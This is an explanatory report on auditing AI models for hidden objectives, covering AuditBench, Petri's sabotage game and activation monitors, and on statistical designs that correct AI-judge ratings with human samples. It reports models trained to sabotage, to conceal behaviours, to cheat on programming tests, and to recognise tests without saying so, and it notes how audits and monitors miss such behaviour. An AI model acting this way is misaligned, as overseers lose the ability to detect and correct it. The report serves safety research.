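| Investigator | Looks for a hidden objective using conversations, training data and interpretability tools | Won the 2025 auditing game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents combined their findings |
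| Evaluator | Builds a test for a behaviour that researchers name | Told models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs |
| Red-teamer | Holds hundreds of probing conversations at once | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The evaluator did best, but it was also the only agent told what to look for. The investigator tended to stick to an early idea. Combining many investigators helped, but the group did only about as well as four independent attempts with a 13% chance each, which would include at least one success 43% of the time. Perhaps the agents kept making the same mistakes, or perhaps the right answer came up and the group didn't recognise it.

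Anthropic had also used the same game to develop the investigator, which may have inflated the investigator's score. The red-teamer needed human help to reach 7 out of 10, because a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

### 56 models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations, each in four versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained two versions on documents describing the behaviour and two on example conversations. They also trained every version not to confess, using a stronger method on one version in each pair that also penalised confessions directly.

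An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each audit by naming up to ten possible behaviours, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many fragments of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
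| A helper model gets the target to write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Without the helper model, they were no better than conversation alone, mainly because the investigator used them poorly. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator could have had the target continue plain text, it never did.

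Interpretability tools helped with some of the easier models. Some versions criticised AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one of the easier versions, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs by talking to the model, and in eight when it could see features related to AI governance. On the models trained more strongly not to confess, the tools made the results slightly worse on average.

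Sometimes a correct label did not help the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, a very good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It is easier to check whether a hypothesis fits the evidence than to think of the right one, as Sheshadri and colleagues put it, and millions of accurate labels would not solve that problem.

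A more capable investigator would probably do better, but how much better is less clear, because nearly every tool failed on the models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on those models was 22.2%, and no tool raised the rate by more than about two percentage points over ordinary conversation.

### Petri and the transcripts that people read

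Some audit tools leave the final judgment to people and help them decide what to read. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, starts from short instructions, each describing a situation to test. An AI auditor turns each instruction into a long conversation with the target model, playing the user and inventing documents or emails as needed. AI judges then score the transcripts for worrying behaviour, so people can read the worst ones first.

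In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Petri in a blind game. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. They ran Petri with the settings from the company's real audits, which produce about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

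He got all five right. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97%, and the chance for each harmless model below 50%. Petri's own summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

The judges had noticed the other two. They had nearly always flagged the individual transcripts that contained sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when the software combined thousands of results. Suppose five transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3. The overall average is then:

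(5 × 10 + 2,095 × 3) ÷ 2,100 = 3.02

Nobody would notice the extra 0.02. A person who sorts the transcripts by score and starts at the top sees all five within minutes.

One person could have read all 2,100 transcripts in a little over a month, or 175 hours at five minutes each. Sorting them let one researcher reach the right answer in two hours. As with other kinds of escalation, this works only if the judges give the bad transcripts high scores. That was easy here because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

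A ranked list can also narrow a search too much. In AuditBench, investigators that could read summaries of Petri's results succeeded slightly less often than those that could only talk to the target (30.9% against 35.5%). They found more cases of a model deferring to users who were wrong, but they asked the target about a third as many questions themselves and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and many investigators spent their time pursuing ideas from them. Anthropic later added 70 scenarios and made it harder for a model to recognise a test.

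Docent, from the non-profit Transluce, works on existing transcripts. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that a user loosely describes a behaviour, such as "sycophancy", and Docent turns the description into a detailed rubric for deciding whether a transcript contains it. Experts can comment on the rubric before Docent applies it to a large collection. As with HealthBench's rubrics, the experts have to anticipate the unusual cases.

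Transluce also trains agents to find situations in which a model behaves badly. One agent simulated a severely depressed user, and the model it was testing encouraged self-harm. Schwettmann points out that a developer can't tell from such a case how often the behaviour would occur with real users. To find that out, someone has to measure behaviour in real conversations or build realistic simulations of users.

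### What a clean audit establishes

Suppose an audit with Petri finds nothing wrong in 2,100 transcripts. The rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 700, assuming that the transcripts are independent and that the judges and the reader recognise every failure. The transcripts are not fully independent, because several come from each instruction. The bound also applies only to conversations like the ones Petri generates, and real users may do things that none of the 700 instructions mention.

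Planted flaws allow a different calculation. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and let s be the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that a flaw is there after a clean result is:

p × (1 − s) ÷ (p × (1 − s) + 1 − p)

With p at 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the success rates reported above give:

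| Chance of finding the flaw | Where the figure comes from | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | One investigator in the 2025 game | 8.8% |
| 22% | Average on AuditBench's hardest models | 8.0% |
| 42% | Many investigators together in the 2025 game | 6.1% |
| 58% | Best tool in AuditBench | 4.5% |
| 95% | A hypothetical excellent audit | 0.6% |

A clean result from today's weaker agents therefore changes very little, while an excellent audit would remove most of the risk.

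Even these figures somewhat overstate the investigator's success, because every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour and the investigator always named several candidates. It never had to decide whether a model was clean, and would presumably have listed suspicions about a harmless one too. The saboteur game was more realistic in this respect because it included two harmless models, but five models are too few to estimate how often such an audit goes wrong.

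Based on their success, Treutlein and colleagues think Anthropic's audits would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. They rightly don't extend this conclusion to a model that deliberately does slightly worse work than it could, since each piece would look like an honest mistake. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks, which the agents did not do well. A model might also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

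### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers plant flaws in models so that they know what auditors should find, much as OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs into code to train CriticGPT. But these tests may measure how well auditors detect traces of the planting. Brief training on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a habit that develops over months of ordinary training may be spread more widely.

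AuditBench gives this worry some support. The investigator's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. If the way researchers plant a flaw can more than halve the success rate, nobody can predict with much confidence the rate for a flaw that arose by itself.

The success rate for natural faults could also be higher, because the planted models were trained to keep their secret and most natural faults don't come with such training. Users noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy within days in April 2025. Anthropic's red-teaming agent also found unplanned behaviour in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. Findings like this show that the tools can detect natural behaviours, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them without knowing how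 many the tools missed.

Developers could improve the estimate by keeping old versions of models whose faults they discovered only after release, and running new audit tools on them without specifying what to look for. The collection would still be biased towards faults that someone eventually noticed.

### Looking inside when there is a reason to

The leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team said it now favours solving particular safety problems over ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

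One of Lindsey's reasons is the growing number of incidents to investigate, including cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. They can reasonably spend days on an incident because it is a single item that somebody has already picked out.

Developers have caught some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, an auditor could read every transcript in full and still miss misbehaviour. Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

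*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces explanations on demand, so nobody has to label millions of features beforehand. The method trains two copies of a model together. One describes the model's internal activity at a given moment in writing, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Better reconstructions earn a higher reward, so the description has to carry a good deal of information about the activity.

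Anthropic used this tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write that it did. Agents also did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they had the tool, sometimes without seeing that model's training data.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward a description for being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that reads like ordinary English but means something else, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. This was feasible for a handful of case studies, but a monitor that described every moment of every conversation would produce far more text than the conversations themselves, and people would again have to choose which descriptions to check.

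## Statistical designs: a few human ratings and many AI ratings

An AI judge can rate every output a model produces, but nobody knows how often the judge is wrong until people have rated some of the same outputs. Evaluators often collect human ratings only to show that the judge agrees with people, then discard them and report the judge's average. In a two-stage design, the judge rates every output, people rate a random subset, and evaluators use the human ratings to correct the judge's average.

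### Correcting the average

The simplest version of the correction is:

estimate = judge's average over all items + average of (human rating − judge's rating) in the subset

If a failure counts as 1 and a good output as 0, the average is the failure rate. Suppose the judge flags 5.1% of a million outputs. People rate a random sample of 1,000 from the million and find 21 failures, while the judge flagged 52 in the same sample. The average difference is (21 − 52) ÷ 1,000, or −3.1 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 5.1% gives an estimated failure rate of 2.0%.

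This works even if the judge is biased. Let H be the average rating that people would give if they rated every item, and J the judge's average over every item. Because the subset is random, the average difference between the human and judge ratings in it equals H − J, apart from sampling error. Adding J gives H, so the judge's bias cancels out, whatever its size, provided that nobody tuned the judge on the same human ratings.

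Survey statisticians have long called this the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea from averages to medians, regression and other statistics, and proved that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about how the predictions were made.

### A million outputs and 1,000 human ratings

A better judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the true failure rate is 2%. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. For 1,000 human ratings alone, it is:

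√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.44 percentage points

The judge's uncorrected average would look far more precise. If the judge flagged 5.1% of the million outputs, the interval would run from about 5.06% to 5.14%, well above the true 2%.

Now suppose a judge disagrees with people on 0.5% of outputs, missing 2,500 failures and wrongly flagging 2,500 good outputs. The difference between the human and AI ratings is plus or minus one for those outputs and zero for the rest, so its variance is about 0.005. The standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.005 ÷ 1,000), or 0.22 points. Getting that precision from human ratings alone would take about 3,900 of them.

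A judge that disagrees on 3% of outputs, again with balanced errors, raises the standard error to 0.55 points. The correction still removes the bias, but it adds more noise than it takes away, so the developer would do better to use the human ratings alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the judge's contribution a weight, w:

estimate = human average in subset + w × (judge's average over all items − judge's average in subset)

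With w = 1 this is the plain correction, and with w = 0 it uses only the human ratings. The best weight is the covariance of the human and AI ratings divided by the variance of the AI ratings, reduced slightly if the subset is a large share of the whole. It comes to 0.87 for the first judge and 0.23 for the second.

| Ratings used | Standard error (points) | Human ratings needed for the same precision without a judge |
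|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human ratings alone | 0.44 | 1,000 |
| With the 0.5% judge, plain correction | 0.22 | 3,900 |
| With the 0.5% judge, weighted | 0.22 | 4,200 |
| With the 3% judge, plain correction | 0.55 | 650 |
| With the 3% judge, weighted | 0.43 | 1,060 |

The 3% judge agrees with people on 97% of outputs but misses three quarters of the failures, so it is nearly useless here. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly warns that judges that accept most answers look accurate when most answers are right.

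The judge doesn't have to rate all million outputs either. If the 0.5% judge rated a random 20,000, the standard error of the plain correction would rise only from 0.22 to 0.24 points. In Google's comparison of human and AI feedback, which used 2023 prices, an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. At those prices, having the judge rate all million outputs would cost $60,000, while 2,900 more human ratings would cost about $1,900. The judge saves much more money when each human rating takes an expert an hour.

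*PPI++* makes the argument from scale in a test on photographs of galaxies, where Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write that the size of the universe "makes human labeling of galaxies impossible". That may be true of the universe, but their dataset had 1,364,122 images, all already labelled, since they could draw their labelled sample from any of them. At ten seconds each, one person could classify that many in about two years. The weighted method did much better on this data than the labelled sample alone because the classifier was very accurate.

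*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference and a rival method on four collections of short texts. On average, both came closer to a reference result than a small set of expert labels did alone. The rival method seemed better overall, but its results varied more between datasets.

### How many human ratings are enough

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human ratings a study needs before it starts. The calculation begins with n*, the number that would be enough without a judge. It also needs R², the square of the correlation between the human ratings and what the judge's ratings predict, which runs from 0 for a useless judge to 1 for a perfect one. If the judge rates N items, Kim's formula can be rearranged to give:

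human ratings needed = N ÷ (1 + (N ÷ n* − 1) ÷ (1 − R²))

With n* = 200 and R² = 0.7, a study needs 65 human ratings if the judge rates 2,000 items, or 92 if it rates 400. It always needs at least n* × (1 − R²) human ratings, which is 60 here, however many items the judge rates. With a weak judge, extra AI ratings barely reduce the number of human ratings needed. At R² = 0.1 and n* = 100, doubling the AI ratings from 200 to 400 reduces it only from 95 to 92.

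Researchers have to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will be too small. If the pilot suggests 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, the design with 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings gives the precision of about 126 human ratings instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R². All of Kim's examples are calculations from the formula, not tests on a real evaluation.

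Kim concludes that even a modest R² reduces the human work. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, is stricter, and suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and calling it too poor to use below 0.2. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. In practice, though, evaluators estimate the weight from the same few human ratings, which adds noise that can cancel a small gain when the sample is small. Kim's and Arawjo's views are therefore closer than they seem. Arawjo's software doesn't report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. By Arawjo's rule, the 0.5% judge, with a squared correlation of 0.76, is well worth using, and the 3% judge, at 0.06, is too poor to use.

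Arawjo's simulations also undermine the usual practice of checking that an AI judge agrees with human raters and then trusting its scores. Comparing two systems on raw AI scores risked finding differences that didn't exist, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real AI judge with "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher to publish a false result.

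### Choosing which outputs people rate

A judge is usually better at some kinds of item than others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation, where 1 is perfect agreement. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the items into groups and chooses how many human ratings to collect for each, with more for the groups where the judge is less reliable.

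In Kim's example there are two groups of 500 items, with R² at 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and a target of n* = 200. The smallest design that meets the target takes 33 human ratings from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, only slightly more. A poor split, with 150 from the group where the judge is good and 45 from the other, also meets the target but takes 195. The largest reduction Kim reports relative to equal rates is 12.9%, for a judge that is very good on one group and very poor on the other. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that stratifying gave considerably narrower intervals when the judge's accuracy, or the model's, differed between subjects.

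Developers can also sample by risk, such as by reading more of the conversations about medicine. This works if every item has a known chance of selection above zero. Developers then divide each rated item's difference by its chance of selection, so an output that had a 1 in 50 chance stands for 50 outputs. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) used weights of this kind in a study of questions to the British prime minister. Government operations made up 17.4% of all the questions but only 5% of a sample drawn to cover rare topics, so each sampled question on that topic counted about three and a half times. Developers can't make this correction if staff read whatever catches their eye, because the chances of selection are then unknown.

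The 0.5% judge shows what different choices do. It flags 20,000 of the million outputs, of which 17,500 are real failures, and misses 2,500 failures among the other 980,000. People have time for 1,000 ratings:

| Flagged outputs rated | Unflagged outputs rated | Failures found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | about 20 | 0.22 |
| 118 | 882 | about 105 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 500 | about 439 | 0.22 |
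| 1,000 | 0 | about 875 | None, because nobody checks for missed failures |

The second row gives the most precise estimate. People spend most of their time on outputs that look fine, which is tedious, but misses among the 980,000 unflagged outputs are the largest source of uncertainty. The last row finds the most failures and is how ordinary escalation works. A developer who treated the unflagged outputs as good would report a failure rate of 1.75% instead of 2%, and couldn't tell from the reviewers' results that 2,500 failures were missing. Statisticians call this verification bias.

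The design in the third row is a reasonable compromise for a developer who wants to remove failures as well as count them. It finds over twenty times as many failures as the design in the first row, with about the same precision. But each failure found among the unflagged outputs stands for 1,960 outputs, so finding one more or one fewer moves the estimate by 0.2 points.

### Reusing a judge's error rates

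It would be cheaper to measure the judge's errors once and use them to correct every later result. If the judge flags a share q of outputs, the correction is:

failure rate = (q − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-positive rate)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs. If a system fails 2% of the time, the judge flags 3.56% of its outputs, and the formula correctly returns 2%. The developer then tests a new agent that also fails 2% of the time but works in longer sessions, where the judge catches only 40% of failures. The judge flags 2.76% of the new agent's outputs, and the formula, still using the 80% catch rate, returns about 1%, so the new agent appears to fail half as often as the old one.

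In practice, an AI judge's error rates seem to vary with what it is judging. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of sessions but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. In the paper's own partly simulated test with four agents, reusing one pair of judge error rates across agents made some estimated success rates wrong by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Collecting new human ratings of a random sample from each agent kept the largest bias below 0.3 points.

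Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help. Where the judge is usually wrong, as on long sessions, adding votes makes the majority wrong more often.

Ameur and colleagues also tested what happens when evaluators check the results after every new item and stop once the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval is meant for a single check. When it was recalculated after each of up to 3,000 items, it contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of simulated runs. A wider interval, designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes another method for repeated checks, which stayed valid even when all its AI judges failed together on about 8% of items. The guarantee comes from choosing the human-rated items at random, so bad judges increase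 the number of human labels needed but don't make the results misleading.

### Asking a person only when it is worth the cost

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a method that chooses for each item whether to ask the AI, a person, both or neither. SCALE decides between two rates that the developer names beforehand, such as whether 10% or 20% of outputs are bad, rather than estimating the rate.

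SCALE keeps a running score of how strongly the evidence favours one rate over the other. A person is twice as likely to find that an output is bad if the rate is 20% as if it is 10%, so each bad output they find doubles the odds in favour of 20%. A good output multiplies the odds by 0.89. With an AI judge that is right 80% of the time on both good and bad outputs, a flag multiplies the odds by only 1.23. If a person then confirms the flag, that multiplies the odds by a further 1.63, for a total of two. People learn more, on average, from checking a flagged output than an unflagged one, so SCALE can send them flagged outputs more often. The test stops when the odds pass a preset limit in either direction. If the items run out first, SCALE uses a conventional test that the developer has chosen in advance.

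The method assumes that human labels are always right, that items are independent and that the developer knows exactly how often the judge errs. Ham and colleagues tested it only in simulations, with no real outputs or reviewers. They set the chance of a wrong conclusion at 1% either way, and compared SCALE with using only people or only AI:

| Cost of a human label, if an AI label costs 1 | Cost of SCALE compared with the cheaper alternative |
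|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15% more |
| 5 | 20% less |
| 10 | 36% less |
| 20 | 21% less |
| 50 | The same |

SCALE uses mostly human labels when they are cheap and almost only AI labels when human ones are very expensive. Mixing the two saves the most at a price ratio close to the one in the Google prices, where a human label cost about eleven times as much as an AI label. In the more recent comparison of human and synthetic training data, a human example cost about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, and at that ratio SCALE would use the AI alone.

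Relying on the AI alone is risky if its error rates have changed. Suppose 10% of outputs are bad, but the judge now flags 30% of good outputs instead of 20%. It would flag 35% of all outputs, more than the 32% expected under SCALE when 20% are bad, and the test would give the wrong result with high confidence.

Ham and colleagues therefore describe a version that first learns the judge's error rates from a pilot in which people and the AI rate the same items. They prove that the cost of the pilot becomes negligible as the developer requires a smaller and smaller chance of error, but it may not be negligible at ordinary settings. If 10% of outputs are bad, finding 100 bad ones for the pilot takes about 1,000 human ratings. At a human cost of 10, the pilot would cost about eleven times as much as the test. A developer could spread that cost over many tests, but only if the judge's errors stay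 the same from one test to the next, an assumption that failed for Ameur and colleagues' agents.

### Which errors reach the reviewers

Many organisations use a simpler rule and send a person any output on which the model's confidence is low. Yorke found that the number of outputs flagged this way can depend heavily on the model's instructions and output format. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the prime minister into 21 topics, using eight reasonable variations of these. The eight setups were about equally accurate when compared with human coders' labels, at 68.2% to 70.3%. But when Yorke flagged every answer with a confidence score below 0.99, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the setups. At those rates, people would have to review between 9,000 and 410,000 of every million outputs.

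With the default setup, the rule flagged 36% of answers, including roughly two thirds of those that differed from the human label. When the model was told to reason step by step, the rule flagged 0.9% of answers and caught fewer than 2% of those that differed. A manager who saw only the small review queue might think the second setup was working very well. Yorke's software sometimes read the score from a point before the final answer, which may explain why the rule flagged so few, but an organisation could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

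Sending people only the questions on which the setups disagree would not solve this. All eight setups gave the same answer on 191 questions where the human coders had chosen another topic, and these account for about half of the default setup's apparent errors. When Yorke dropped the questions on which the setups disagreed, the default setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed.

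A small random sample of the unflagged answers would reveal the problem. If people rated 200 of the answers that the rule had passed in the step-by-step setup, they would disagree with about 63 of them. Rating all 200 would take a little over three hours at a minute each.

### Rare failures and mistaken ratings

These designs estimate a failure rate but, like any audit sample, leave most individual failures uncorrected. They also stop working when failures are very rare. Suppose ten outputs in a million are dangerous. A random subset of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, and if the judge and the raters agree on all 1,000, the formula gives a standard error close to zero. That is misleading because, by the rule of three, the judge and raters could still disagree on as many as 0.3% of outputs, or 3,000 in the million. To find the ten dangerous outputs, a developer needs a targeted search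 like the one Thiel ran on LAION-5B.

The correction also can't make up for raters who are wrong. Kim and the 2025 benchmark both treat human or expert ratings as the truth and acknowledge that this is a simplification. Suppose a judge finds all 20,000 failures with no false alarms, but human raters recognise only half of them. In the subset, the judge flags about 20 outputs and people flag about 10, so the correction lowers the estimate from the true 2% to 1%. In other cases there is no single right answer. Yorke describes a question about a women's refuge in financial trouble, which the human coders filed under law and crime and three of the eight setups filed under social welfare. In both situations, it would help to have experts examine the disagreements between the judge and the raters. There are few to read, about five in 1,000 ratings with the 0.5% judge.

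If a developer trains a model to score well with the judge, the judge becomes a worse guide to quality, as in the experiments on reward models. A correction based on human ratings of the old model's outputs would then be biased, so the developer would need fresh ratings of the new model's outputs. With those, the correction would still be unbiased, though less precise.

The human-rated items must also represent the ones the developer cares about. Suppose a model fails in 2% of real conversations but only 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. People who rate test conversations will estimate 0.5%, however many they read. Reading transcripts can't easily rule out this problem, because Anthropic found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't write that it did. The developer can avoid much of the problem by sampling real conversations after they have ended, when the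 model can no longer change what it did. But that requires users' permission, and no such conversations exist before a model's release.
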